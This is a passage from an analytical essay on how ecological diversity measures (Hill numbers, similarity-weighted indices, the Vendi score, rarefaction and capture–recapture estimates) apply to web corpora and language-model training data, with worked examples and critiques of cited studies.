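von Csefalvay (2015), in *Ecological metrics of diversity in understanding social media*, applied these indices to tweets under 12 hashtags from October to December 2014. He treated each account as a species and each tweet as an individual animal. He reported entropy and the HHI, which convert to the Hill numbers below for three of the hashtags. The first belonged to a bitter dispute over video games, the second to the movement against police violence towards Black Americans, and the third to an MTV promotion.

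| | #gamergate | #blacklivesmatter | #mtvstars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3,711,580 | 216,097 | 103,400 |
| Accounts (D_0) | 146,472 | 101,539 | 26,638 |
| D_1 | about 5,650 | about 44,000 | about 1,000 |
| D_2 | about 1,500 | about 8,300 | about 70 |

The #gamergate sample has 44% more accounts than the #blacklivesmatter sample, but it is only about an eighth as diverse by D_1 because a small number of its accounts posted so much. Its accounts averaged 25 tweets each, compared with two for #blacklivesmatter. In the #mtvstars sample, D_2 is tiny compared with the number of accounts, which von Csefalvay attributes to a few media outlets and celebrity bloggers.

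He recommends the HHI for detecting dominance, partly because it depends little on the number of accounts. In the #gamergate sample, the busiest tenth of accounts contributed more than 99.9% of the HHI, so the other 130,000 or so barely affected it.

The study measures how evenly people took part, and gives little evidence of how much they disagreed. Von Csefalvay suggests that the number of contributors affects the chance of meeting divergent opinions, but that is true only if different accounts tend to post different opinions. Ten thousand people who post the same slogan count as ten thousand kinds. The samples also ranged from about a thousand tweets to 3.7 million, which makes their richness hard to compare.

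Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge*, came closer to counting ideas. They gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They used another model to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, then grouped claims that implied each other and treated each group as a kind. They calculated D_1 for each topic, rejecting richness because it ignores how often a model makes each claim, and raw entropy because its logarithmic scale doesn't allow statements such as "twice as diverse".

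Diversity generally rose with newer models from late 2022 to 2025, but no system matched the variety of claims in the top 40 web pages from a Google search. This is evidence about the range of claims that models express, part of the third step in the chain. It doesn't connect that range to the training text, because Wright and colleagues didn't vary that text. It also concerns claims about the world, which are not the same as values. Wright and colleagues also grouped the claims imperfectly. In a check of claims left outside a group, about 14% belonged inside it. Such errors inflate diversity, because a paraphrase then counts as a new kind of claim.

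### Where the analogy breaks down

A heron stays the same species when it moves to another lake, but an essay copied by a hundred sites can look like a hundred kinds of text if each site counts as a kind. Suppose the 36 small sites in corpus B all carry the same advertisement for used cars. Richness is then 37 if we count sites, but only 2 if we count different texts.

Close imitation is harder to handle than exact copying, because ordinary Hill numbers depend only on each kind's share, not on how different the kinds are. Leinster and Cobbold complain that by the usual measures a community of six very different species is no more diverse than one of six species of barnacle. The same problem arises in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025), which used D_1 to describe groups of up to 16 language models. Each model had equal weight, so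 D_1 equaled the number of models. All 16 started as identical copies and then trained on different random slices of one dataset, and they would have scored 16 however similar they turned out.

Leinster and Cobbold's remedy is to give every pair of kinds a similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They then calculate each kind's ordinariness, o_i, which is the average similarity between that kind and a randomly chosen member of the whole. A kind always has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its ordinariness is at least its own share. The formula becomes:

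D_q = (Σ p_i × o_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

If different kinds have nothing in common, o_i equals p_i and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number. At order 0, each kind adds p_i / o_i to the total. If the 36 small sites in B have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0 to the platform, each has an ordinariness of 0.01 + 35 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.325 and adds about 0.03. The platform adds 1, so the diversity of order 0 is 2.1 instead of 37. If one of the 36 is the ferry pilot's site, and it resembles nothing else in the corpus, that site adds 1 and the total is 3.1. An unusual voice has to be both rare and different, so this measure fits the idea much better than a count of sites does.

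The adjustment can reverse a comparison. When Leinster and Cobbold treated all species as equally different, one group of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rainforest was at least as diverse in the canopy as in the undergrowth at every order. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the undergrowth was more diverse for orders above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. They admit that the 0.5 was arbitrary. Anyone applying the method to moral outlooks would also have to choose similarities, such as that between pacifism and vegetarianism, and the result could depend on those choices.

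Extinction also works differently, because a lost species is gone for good, whereas someone who has never heard of the pilot may come to the same view of dams. His viewpoint may therefore not be lost when his site closes, even though the text is.

Hill numbers also don't reflect which kinds are present. If a coupon site of the same size replaced the pilot's site, every ordinary Hill number would stay the same. Conservationists have met this problem. In *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, Fletcher, Green and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 years of bird counts from an abandoned farm in northeast England that was turning back into woodland. Woodland birds increased in number of species and abundance, which was the aim. But total richness fell because farmland birds left, so the project would have looked like a failure if judged by richness alone.

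Fletcher and colleagues also point out that richness rises when a single bird of a new species arrives, but falls only when every bird of an existing species is gone. Similarly, one page on a new domain adds to the number of sites on the web, while the pilot could delete 39 of his 40 essays without reducing it. Richness can therefore hold steady or rise while most small sites are shrinking.

Their answer is to measure the species that matter to the goal. This is fairly easy for birds, since ornithologists know which ones live in woods. Nobody has a list of the web's unusual voices, and a list drawn up today would omit those that had already vanished without trace. A researcher could instead randomly sample small sites from an old snapshot and track what happened to each one. This would at least show whether the lost sites belonged to people like the pilot or were coupon sites.

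More diversity isn't always better. Some views are rare because they are cruel, and others because people examined them and found them false. Spam is a more immediate problem, because the measures that give rare voices the most weight are also the easiest for spam to inflate. Suppose spammers add text to corpus B on a thousand new domains, and their text makes up 1% of the new total. Richness rises from 37 to 1,037, and D_0.5 nearly triples, from 19.4 to 56.9. D_1 rises by 11% and D_2 by 2%. Adjusting for similarity would help if the spam were repetitive, but not if it were gibberish.

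## What should be counted: sites, authors, topics or viewpoints?

Counted by site, Corpus B, the invented collection in which one platform supplies 64% of the text and 36 small sites supply 1% each, has a D_2 of about 2.4. Suppose a different author writes each small site, and 64 other authors contribute equally to the platform. Counted by author, the same text has 100 equal kinds, so its diversity is 100 at every order.

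The value changes with the unit counted. Suppose all 100 people write about dams. Sixty want more dams, 39 want fewer, and one, the ferry pilot, objects to any decision whose effects outlive the people who made it.

| Kind counted | Number of kinds (D_0) | D_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 37 | 2.4 |
| Author | 100 | 100 |
| Topic | 1 | 1 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 2.0 |

If the pilot closes his site, the number of sites falls by 3%, authors by 1% and viewpoints by a third, while the number of topics stays the same. The hypothesis about lost voices concerns authors and viewpoints, but most measurements use sites and topics, which are much easier to extract from a crawl.

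### Domains and hosts

Every captured page has a URL, so a count of domains needs no other metadata. The count shows roughly how many separate owners could take their pages offline, so it is useful for the first claim in the chain, that the web consolidates. Domains are a poor unit for the second claim, that the corpus narrows, because one domain can contain the work of millions of writers.

Wettig and colleagues counted the domains in a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. About 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 documents each. The other 14.7 million, or 99.9% of the total, had fewer, and the pilot's site would be among them. Wettig and colleagues concluded that domains were too fine a unit for organising a corpus. Domains are also often too coarse for a study of voices, since any of the 18,500 largest might be a platform with many authors.

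A host is the part of a web address between "https://" and the next slash. The English and German Wikipedias are two hosts, en.wikipedia.org and de.wikipedia.org, on one domain. Blogger gives each blog its own host, so counting hosts would separate the pilot from Blogger's other users. But it would not separate the writers on Reddit, who all share a host, and it would split a single service like Wikipedia by language.

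Researchers don't always use "host" and "domain" consistently. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, counted hosts in several well-known corpora but called them domains, so patents.google.com is separate from Google's other pages. Wettig and colleagues removed the first part of the host name before counting. The two sets of domain counts are therefore not comparable, even though both teams included people at the Allen Institute for AI.

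Counting hosts or domains sometimes gives similar results. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 131,514 links in AI systems' answers to questions about companies. The links led to 23,399 hosts or 21,033 domains. The most-cited 21.0% of hosts accounted for 80% of the links, as did the most-cited 18.4% of domains. These are citations in answers, though, and the gap would probably be much larger in a corpus full of blogs.

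Neither unit reliably identifies a publisher. In Żatuchin's data, the most cited domain for questions in Lithuanian combined a business newspaper with a separate service on another host. The opposite error occurs when one company runs forty websites that look like independent sources.

### Tokens or documents?

After choosing a unit, a researcher has to decide how to calculate its share. In C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl, Elazar and colleagues found that the New York Times had the most documents, while Google's patent site had the most tokens.

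Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) report a far larger difference in *RefinedGAW*. They processed 26 crawls of German academic websites into 111 million distinct web texts and 11 million distinct PDF texts. One host supplied 9.3% of the tokens in the web texts but only 0.09% of the documents. Given the collection's total size, that host's documents must average about 213,000 tokens, compared with a median of 337 for all web texts.

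The top host adds 0.093², or about 0.0086, to the HHI if we weight by tokens, but less than a millionth if we weight by documents. The eight hosts with the most text supplied 33.4% of the tokens, which is enough to keep D_2 below 60 however many other hosts there are. They supplied only 4.5% of the documents, so the same collection could look far more diverse if we weight by documents. Among the PDFs, the top eight hosts had 12.6% of the tokens and 12.1% of the documents, so the choice of weighting made little difference there.

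Tokens are a better weight than documents for estimating what a model learns from, because pretraining consists of predicting tokens. But a page of 200,000 tokens could be a data table, so a large share of tokens need not mean a large share of opinion. Document counts give a one-line comment as much weight as a book, and they depend on how authors divide up their work. If the pilot put all forty essays on one page, his weight would fall to one fortieth of what it was, even though the text would be the same.

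A third option is to give every author equal weight. This measures how many people's writing got into the corpus, while token shares measure how much of the corpus each person wrote. A voice can be left out entirely or reduced to a small share of the text, so a study of lost voices needs both figures.

### Authors

Of these units, the author is the closest to a voice, but crawls seldom record authors in a usable form. On a personal site, the host is a reasonable substitute. A researcher needs the byline on a news site and the username beside each post on a forum, which may be lost during text extraction. Idahl and colleagues, for example, set their extraction software to leave out comments, so their data excludes anyone who wrote only in the comments.

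Counting usernames can also give the wrong number of authors, because one person may have several accounts and several employees may post under a company's name. Linking accounts to real people would correct some of these errors, but it would mean compiling profiles of people who never agreed to it. Idahl and colleagues warn that even web addresses can reveal someone's identity, and say that nobody should use their dataset to profile individuals over time.

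The deeper problem is that authors can agree with each other, as with the Twitter accounts under one hashtag. In the dams example, 100 authors hold three views.

### Topics and formats

Software can assign a topic to a page from its text alone. Wettig and colleagues began with existing systems, such as a volunteer-run web directory and Google's advertising categories, and settled on 24 topics and 24 formats. Each page gets one topic, which is what it is about, and one format, which is its style, purpose and setting. The researchers had a large language model label sample pages, then used those labels to train a much smaller model to label the whole corpus.

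The pilot's outlook would be spread across several topics. His timetables belong under Transportation. An essay against dams might go under Politics, which includes activism, or Industrial, which includes utilities. His attack on perpetual trusts might count as Finance & Business, and a more abstract essay as Literature, which includes philosophy. A researcher could count every topic correctly and still not discover that all of these pages reflect the same conviction.

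Formats say more about who is writing. These are the ones most relevant to individual voices:

| Format | Share of corpus | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | An individual's experiences and opinions |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | Discussion forums such as Reddit, and comments under articles |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | Essays, memoirs and long articles by professional writers |
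| About (Personal) | 1.1% | People's descriptions of themselves on their own sites |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | Sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange |

Personal blogs and personal "about" pages make up 24% of the corpus, and the two kinds of forum make up about 9%. This is some evidence that individuals still wrote a substantial share of the web text left after basic cleaning. It doesn't show how many had their own domains, because a blog on a large platform has the same format as one on its author's site. The pilot's essays might count as either Personal Blog or Nonfiction Writing, depending on how professional they seem.

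Wettig and colleagues' published shares give a D_2 of about 19 for topics and 10 for formats. Both figures depend on where the researchers drew the category boundaries, so they don't show that the corpus is twice as diverse in topic as in format. For instance, the researchers merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling model had trouble telling them apart. Keeping them separate would have raised the format score. Such scores are useful for comparing corpora labelled with the same categories, but mean little on their own.

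Labelling errors matter most for rare categories. On pages where the large model was confident, the small model agreed with it about the format 91.8% of the time overall, but only 80.5% of the time for the worst format. Suppose a format truly makes up 0.5% of a corpus, and the classifier wrongly assigns 1% of all other pages to it. Its measured share would be about 1.5%, three times its true share.

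### Viewpoints

A viewpoint here means a position on a question, such as whether the dead should control how people spend their money. To count viewpoints, a researcher needs a list of questions, a list of positions on each, and a label for every relevant page, none of which come with a crawl. The labels also have to distinguish people who hold a view from those who quote it, mock it or describe it in an encyclopedia.

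Computing time is no longer a great obstacle. Idahl and colleagues used a language model to label 122 million documents with 18 properties, including educational value and commercial bias, in about 2,000 hours on one high-end chip. None of the properties is a moral or political position, but the same method could label those too.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the pilot's view appears on one page in a million, and a classifier finds every such page but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will produce about a thousand false matches for each real one. An error rate that is harmless when counting blogs makes a raw count of rare viewpoints worthless, so people would have to check the matches.

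A list of positions drawn up in advance will also omit any view its compilers have never heard of, and those views may be the most worth finding. Researchers can instead derive the categories from the text, as Wright and colleagues did by grouping claims that implied each other. They must then decide how similar two claims have to be to count as one. The pilot and an angler both think dams are wrong, the pilot because dams outlive the people who chose them and the angler because dams kill salmon. Whether these are one viewpoint or two depends on the purpose of the study.

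### Measures that allow for similarity

Leinster and Cobbold designed their measure partly to make such decisions matter less. In one of their examples, three species have shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, so D_2 is 2.17. Biologists then reclassify the largest as two species with 30% each. D_2 rises to 3.57 if we treat the new species as completely different, but only to 2.26 if we give them a similarity of 0.9. Similarly, splitting the opponents of dams into two similar groups would barely change the score.

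The method doesn't need categories. A researcher can treat every page as its own kind and supply only a similarity for each pair. At order 2, the formula reduces to 1 divided by the average similarity between two pages drawn at random with replacement.

In a collection of three equally weighted pages, suppose the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. The average similarity between the first page and a page drawn at random is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or 0.633. The second page has the same average, and the third has an average of 0.333. The mean of these three averages is 0.533, so the diversity is 1/0.533, or about 1.9. This is a little below 2 because order 2 gives extra weight to the larger group.

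Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed another measure that uses the same similarities. Put them in a grid with a row and a column for each page, and divide every entry by the number of pages. Linear algebra can break the grid down into independent patterns, each with a strength called an eigenvalue. The strengths add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the formula for D_1:

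Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

Here λ_i is the strength of pattern i. In the three-page example, the content that the two similar pages share has a strength of 1.9/3, or 0.633. The difference between them has a strength of 0.1/3, or 0.033, and the third page has a strength of 1/3, or 0.333. These strengths give a score of about 2.2.

The two results, 1.9 and 2.2, differ partly because they have different orders. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the Vendi score to every order by putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula, so we can compare the two measures at the same order.

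| Order q | Leinster and Cobbold's measure | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.95 |

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend measuring diversity at orders between 0.1 and 0.5, because the original score can miss rare kinds. In one of their tests, the original score was about 3 for a collection with four kinds, one of them very rare. But low orders also exaggerate trivial differences. At order 0, the three pages score 3 even if the first two have a similarity of 0.999. Nearly every page on the web differs at least slightly from every other, so a low-order Vendi score could rise because wording became more varied, even as rare opinions disappeared. Leinster and Cobbold's measure is less affected by such small differences.

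The Vendi score has an advantage when opinions on different questions tend to go together. Suppose four essays each take a side on dams and a side on inherited wealth. Two essays have a similarity of 1 if they agree on both questions, 0.5 if they agree on one, and 0 if they agree on neither. In one collection, the essays cover all four combinations of views. In another, two essays favour both dams and inheritance, and two oppose both. Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 2 for both collections at every order, because each essay's average similarity to its collection, including itself, is 0.5. The Vendi score is 2.8 for the first collection and 2 for the second, so it is worth calculating for anyone who cares about people with unusual combinations of views.

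Both measures are slow to compute on a large corpus, since a billion pages form about half a billion billion pairs. Friedman and Dieng describe a shortcut that represents each page as a list of numbers and calculates similarities from those lists. The computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of pages. But the grid can't have more patterns than each list has numbers. With lists of 384 numbers, a common length, the Vendi score can't exceed 384 even if the corpus contains a million unrelated outlooks.

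### Do embeddings register differences of value?

Both measures depend on the similarities a researcher supplies. For large collections, these usually come from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If the embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, a high score means only that the corpus covers many subjects.

Wettig and colleagues grouped the pages of their corpus into 24 clusters by embedding and compared the clusters with their own topic and format labels. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The score was 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for format, and the results were almost the same with 576 clusters. A method that barely distinguishes a forum thread from an encyclopedia article may not distinguish two essays on one subject that reach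 opposite conclusions.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, carried out a broader test of 21 diversity measures. They complain that researchers often call a dataset diverse without specifying in what respect, and they separate three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the texts are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. (Richness measures variety alone. Other Hill numbers combine it with balance, and the measures in the previous table add disparity.)

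For each component, Su and colleagues built series of five collections in which only that component increased, then checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. They used artificial data and Wikipedia sentences categorized by topic, and scored each measure by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Six measures scored at least 0.9 on all three components with the artificial data, but none did with the Wikipedia sentences. Graph Entropy, which is based on a network of the embeddings, came closest with an average of 0.88, while the Vendi score averaged 0.77.

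The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of texts, did considerably worse. This also counts against Leinster and Cobbold's measure at order 2, at least with these embeddings. For collections of equal size, their measure is a simple transformation of the average distance, so it would have ranked the collections identically.

This is a better way to validate a measure than most alternatives. Some researchers check whether a measure agrees with people's judgements of diversity, but Su and colleagues point out that writing quality can sway those judgements. Others check whether models trained on higher-scoring data perform better, which could happen for reasons unrelated to diversity.

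The choice of embedding model also mattered. As expected, a model for representing writing style failed to detect differences in meaning. Even among models for representing meaning, the average distance detected balance well with one and poorly with another. A result about values that rests on a single embedding model would therefore need checking with others.

Su and colleagues tested topics, so their results don't show whether any measure can detect moral disagreement. Their categories were also fairly large. In the test of variety, the smallest had 200 of the 10,000 sentences, or 2%, far more than the pilot's one token in 150 million.

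Embeddings may distinguish values less well than topics. An essay for dams and an essay against them share most of their vocabulary. Developers also train many embedding models for search, and someone who searches for "dams" probably wants to see both essays, so this training could push opposing views closer together.

The same method could test this. A researcher could collect passages on one question, such as perpetual trusts, have them all rewritten in one style, and build a series of collections containing one to five positions. A valid measure of viewpoints should rise with the number of positions. A second series would add subjects while keeping the mix of moral outlooks constant, and the score should stay roughly flat. If it rose, a corpus could lose the pilot's essays, gain some pages about knitting, and score higher.

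## How can diversity be compared when most of the web is never sampled?

Suppose the members of a forum link to only ten sites, each equally often. Ten random links reach about 6.5 different sites on average, because each site has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of being missed. A hundred links almost always reach all ten. The number of different sites per link therefore falls from 0.65 to 0.10 as the sample grows, although the forum hasn't changed.

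*Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) points out that a larger sample tends to raise every Hill number, though the effect shrinks as the order rises. Richness, the Hill number of order zero, is therefore affected most. This applies to snapshots of the web as well as to samples of beetles or tweets.

### Which of the Reddit trends survive?

The link originality that McCarthy and colleagues measured is this ratio. The number of links posted on Reddit each month kept growing until 2019, so the ratio would have tended to fall even if people's linking habits had stayed the same.

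A random sample of 100 links would reach more than the five domains given in the World Economic Forum summary. The summary based that figure on the ratio for a whole month, which was about five domains per 100 links. In 2019 the top ten domains received about 60% of Reddit's links, so no domain outside the top ten can have received more than 6%. Under those limits, 100 random links would reach at least 16 domains on average, and probably far more.

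The evidence of concentration at the top is much more reliable. A researcher can estimate the HHI without bias from a sample of any size by counting how many pairs of links lead to the same domain. McCarthy and colleagues instead summed the squared shares, which overstates the HHI in small samples. Ten equal sites have a true HHI of 0.10, but the sum averages 0.19 for ten links and 0.109 for a hundred. Sample growth alone therefore lowers the measured HHI, so it cannot explain the rise on Reddit. For much the same reason, it cannot explain the rise in the top ten's share.

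The evidence for growth in active domains is weaker, because a larger set of links will include more domains even if people's linking habits don't change. The Reddit data therefore show that the leading domains gained share, but not whether the variety of sites people linked to grew or shrank.

Twitter offers a cleaner test because the number of links there peaked around 2016 or 2017 and then declined. That decline alone should have raised link originality, so a fall in originality during those years would be real evidence of narrowing. McCarthy and colleagues don't analyse those years separately, but they have published their data, so somebody could draw the same number of links from every month and count the domains again.

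### How much has a sample missed?

Equal sample sizes remove the crudest error, but a sample large enough to capture nearly everything in a uniform corpus may capture very little of a varied one. It therefore helps to estimate how much each sample has missed. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a way to do this while breaking codes in the Second World War (Chiu and Chao, 2016, *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*).

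A random sample of 100 web pages might come from 36 sites, of which 20 appear once, ten appear twice, and six appear ten times each. If the pages are put in random order, the last page's site does not appear among the first 99 only if it appears once in the whole sample, which is true of 20 pages in 100. The next page drawn from the web should have about the same chance, 20%, of coming from an unseen site.

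The other 80% is the sample coverage, the share of all pages that belong to sites already in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of it is 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the sample size. (A refinement that also uses the kinds seen twice gives 0.802 here.) Sample coverage differs from crawl coverage, which is the share of eligible pages that one crawl fetches. A hundred pages may be a negligible fraction of the web and still have a sample coverage of 80%, if most of the web's pages are on a few sites.

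Estimating the number of unseen sites is harder. The common sites are no help, because they would turn up in any sample. The information comes from sites that the sample nearly missed. If many appear once and few appear twice, there are probably many more that appear zero times. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a formula, with f₂ for the number of kinds seen twice:

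unseen kinds ≈ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example, this is 0.99 × 400/20, or about 20. The total is therefore about 56 sites, of which the sample found 36.

Chao1 estimates a lower bound, and the true number may be far higher. The missing 20% of pages could belong to 20 sites with 1% each or to thousands of tiny ones. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) argues that many different communities are consistent with the same sample, so any extrapolation to the full number of kinds relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the sample.

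A sample can also have high coverage and still miss nearly every kind. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* gives the example of a community in which three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of the individuals, and 100 more species make up 0.05% each. A sample of three individuals, one from each dominant species, has a sample coverage of 95% but misses 100 of the 103 species. The ferry pilot's essays, which might supply one token in 150 million, could easily be in the last fraction of a percent that a sample doesn't cover.

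### Cutting samples down to equal coverage

Rarefaction means cutting the larger sample down before comparing. Ecologists traditionally cut samples to equal size, but *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) proposed cutting them to equal sample coverage. Its appendix includes beetle counts from two Costa Rican sites that show how much this choice matters. The first three rows below are the published counts, and the rest are calculated from them.

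| | Regrown forest | Old forest |
|---|---|---|
| Beetles caught | 976 | 237 |
| Species found | 140 | 112 |
| Species seen once / twice | 70 / 17 | 84 / 10 |
| Estimated sample coverage | 93% | 65% |
| Chao1 estimate of all species | about 284 | about 463 |
| Species at equal size (237 beetles) | about 70 | 112 |
| Species at equal coverage (65%) | about 31 | 112 |

The old forest has more species than the regrown forest by every corrected figure, although the raw counts show the reverse. The size of the gap depends on the correction. The old forest has 1.6 times as many species at equal sample size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage. About 55 beetles are enough to cover 65% of the regrown forest's population, because a few species there are so common.

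Chao and Jost argue that equal-sized samples misrepresent such ratios, since a sample large enough for a species-poor community is too small for a species-rich one. *On species richness and rarefaction* is more neutral, saying that comparisons at equal size and at equal coverage measure different aspects of richness. For training text, a comparison at equal size shows how many sites a reader meets in, say, a million pages. A comparison at equal coverage shows how many sites it takes to supply a given share of all the text, which is closer to what we usually mean by a diverse corpus.

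Wright and colleagues used the coverage method in their study of claims made by language models. Every model had answered the same number of requests, but they reasoned that this could make a repetitive model look too diverse next to a varied one, because the sample would include nearly all of the repetitive model's claims and miss many of the varied model's. They therefore reduced each model's claims to the lowest sample coverage that any model achieved. The Google results often had even lower coverage, and they did not adjust for this, so the comparison understates how much more varied the search results were than the models' claims.

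### Duplicates and spam

Both formulas depend heavily on the kinds seen once, and web data get these badly wrong.

Duplicate pages make kinds that were seen once count as seen twice. Suppose a crawler mistakenly fetched again the pages from ten of the 20 sites seen once in the example. The sample would then have 110 pages, with ten sites seen once and 20 seen twice. Estimated sample coverage would rise from 80% to 91%, and the estimated number of unseen sites would fall from about 20 to between two and three.

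Spam does the opposite. If the original sample also included 30 spam pages, each on its own throwaway domain, then 50 sites would appear once. Estimated sample coverage would drop to 62%, and the estimated number of unseen sites would rise to about 124. The increase is correct in one sense, because there probably are many more spam domains, but it would be a mistake to report them as undiscovered authors.

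Microbiologists have a similar difficulty. Errors in reading DNA create false species that appear once, and Chiu and Chao cite samples in which species seen once made up more than 60% of the total. They discard the observed number of species seen once and estimate the true number from how many species were seen two, three and four times, assuming that the same error seldom occurs twice. This method could help with garbled addresses or failed text extraction. It would work poorly for spam, because spammers often fill the domains they register with pages.

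Duplication also varies between snapshots. Thompson and Tong (2018), in *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?*, estimated that 34.9% of the pages in the April 2014 snapshot repeated an address already in it, compared with 1.2% in April 2017. For identical content, the estimates were 14.8% and 0.9%. The main causes of duplication were shared error pages and addresses that differ only in the settings after a question mark. Unless duplicates are removed, an apparent increase in diversity between these two snapshots could come entirely from improvements to the crawler.

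### From fish to web pages

The methods so far estimate how many kinds a sample missed. To estimate how many pages a crawl missed, researchers borrowed another technique from biology. Suppose biologists catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If ten of the 50 fish they catch later are marked, about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake holds about 500. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish caught both times.

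*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) traces the method's use on the web to Lawrence and Giles, who in 1998 treated six search engines as six samples and estimated the size of the web from their overlaps. They knew their estimate was a lower bound, because search engines tend to find the same well-linked pages, which makes the overlap larger than chance would produce and the estimate too low. In 2004 Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data with a model in which some pages are harder to find than others, and the estimate rose to about 2.5 times the original. The simple method overlooks poorly linked pages, which probably include many unusual voices.

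The web has no definite number of pages, because a site can generate new addresses forever, as a calendar with a "next month" link can. Allison (2025) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list, in *CC as % of the web?*, what share of the open web the collection covers, and the computer scientist Henry Thompson replied, "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Crawl coverage is therefore meaningful only for a limited population of pages. Paris, Paris and Baumann use the pages that a particular crawler could in principle have fetched, given its starting points and rules.

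### The urn model step by step

The fish method also assumes that no fish are born or die between catches, but web pages constantly appear and disappear. The urn model accounts for this by including the share of eligible pages that survives from one crawl to the next (α) and the share that each crawl fetches (c).

A page from one crawl reappears in a crawl t rounds later if it survives all t rounds, with probability α^t, and the crawler fetches it, with probability c. The expected overlap is therefore c × α^t.

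Two overlaps are enough to calculate both c and α. Suppose 33.6% of a crawl's pages reappear after one year and 24.5% after two. The second figure is 0.73 times the first, so α is 0.73 a year. Dividing 33.6% by 0.73 gives a c of 46%, the overlap that two independent crawls made at the same moment would have. Paris, Paris and Baumann obtained these values from 15 crawls of German university websites, made between 2013 and 2021, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the overlaps. They estimate that a typical crawl fetched 46% of the eligible pages, and that half of all pages dropped out within about 2.2 years.

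A later paper by Paris and colleagues adds a second kind of evidence, the discovery curve, which is the running total of distinct pages found across successive crawls. The table shows how this total grows if 80% of pages remain from one crawl to the next and each crawl fetches half of the pages online at the time.

| Crawl | Eligible pages already in the collection | New pages in this crawl | Running total (1 = one crawl's worth) |
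|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 1.60 |
| Third | 56% | 44% | 2.04 |
| Fourth | 62% | 38% | 2.42 |
| Long run | 67% | 33% | rises by 0.33 per crawl |

In the second row, the first crawl fetched 50% of the pages and 80% of those survived, so 40% of the pages available to the second crawl were already in the collection. The 60% that the second crawl could newly discover were not all new to the web, since 20 points are pages created after the first crawl and 40 points are older pages that the first crawl missed. If no page ever disappeared, discoveries would eventually stop, so steady discoveries are a sign of turnover.

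The overlaps and the discovery curve lead to different estimates for the domains in Common Crawl's snapshots from 2020 to 2025, although both depend on the same α and c and should therefore agree. The overlaps suggest that domains survive for a long time, while the discovery curve suggests that they turn over quickly.

Two populations could explain the disagreement. Suppose someone estimates how long people stay in a seaside town by watching the main square. Most of the faces they see repeatedly belong to residents, so from those they would conclude that hardly anyone leaves, but most new faces belong to tourists, so from those they would conclude that everyone leaves within a week.

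Paris and colleagues therefore divide the urn into a core, which never disappears and which every crawl fetches, and a shell, which has its own survival rate and crawl coverage. If k is the core's share, the overlap becomes:

k + (1 − k) × c × α^t

However far apart two crawls are, their overlap never falls below k. With this change, the two kinds of evidence both put the core at about 0.4 of the domains, with a crawl coverage of about 0.78. (There seems to be a slip in the formula. By the model's own definitions, k should be the core's share of a single crawl, which exceeds its share of all eligible domains because the crawler never misses it. Correcting for this would lower the estimate from overlaps to about 0.34, but would leave the discovery curve's estimate unchanged.)

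The estimates of the shell's crawl coverage still differ somewhat, which Paris and colleagues take as evidence that the shell is a mixture. That seems likely, since it would have to include both a blog that a crawler captures most months and one it has captured once in five years. Paris and colleagues describe the core as well-linked sites that any competently built crawler would keep. The pilot's site, whose one link comes from a local history society, would almost certainly be in the shell.

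For the German academic web, the same method gives a core of only 0.06. The German figures count pages, while the Common Crawl figures count domains, and a domain survives as long as the crawler still finds one page on it. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that German university sites are less stable than others.

The paper defines the survival rate, α, per crawl, which would make the German value of 0.62 a half-yearly rate, but that value fits the earlier results only if it is yearly. The simple model predicts an overlap of 24% after two years. The core-and-shell model predicts the same overlap if α is yearly, but only 13% if it is half-yearly. If the rate is yearly, about 21% of the shell's pages drop out in half a year, not 38%.

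### Dead pages and neglected ones

The model can't distinguish a dead page from one that the crawler has stopped visiting. If a page goes missing for several crawls and then comes back, it could have been online all along, or a new page could have taken over its address, and the data would look the same in both cases.

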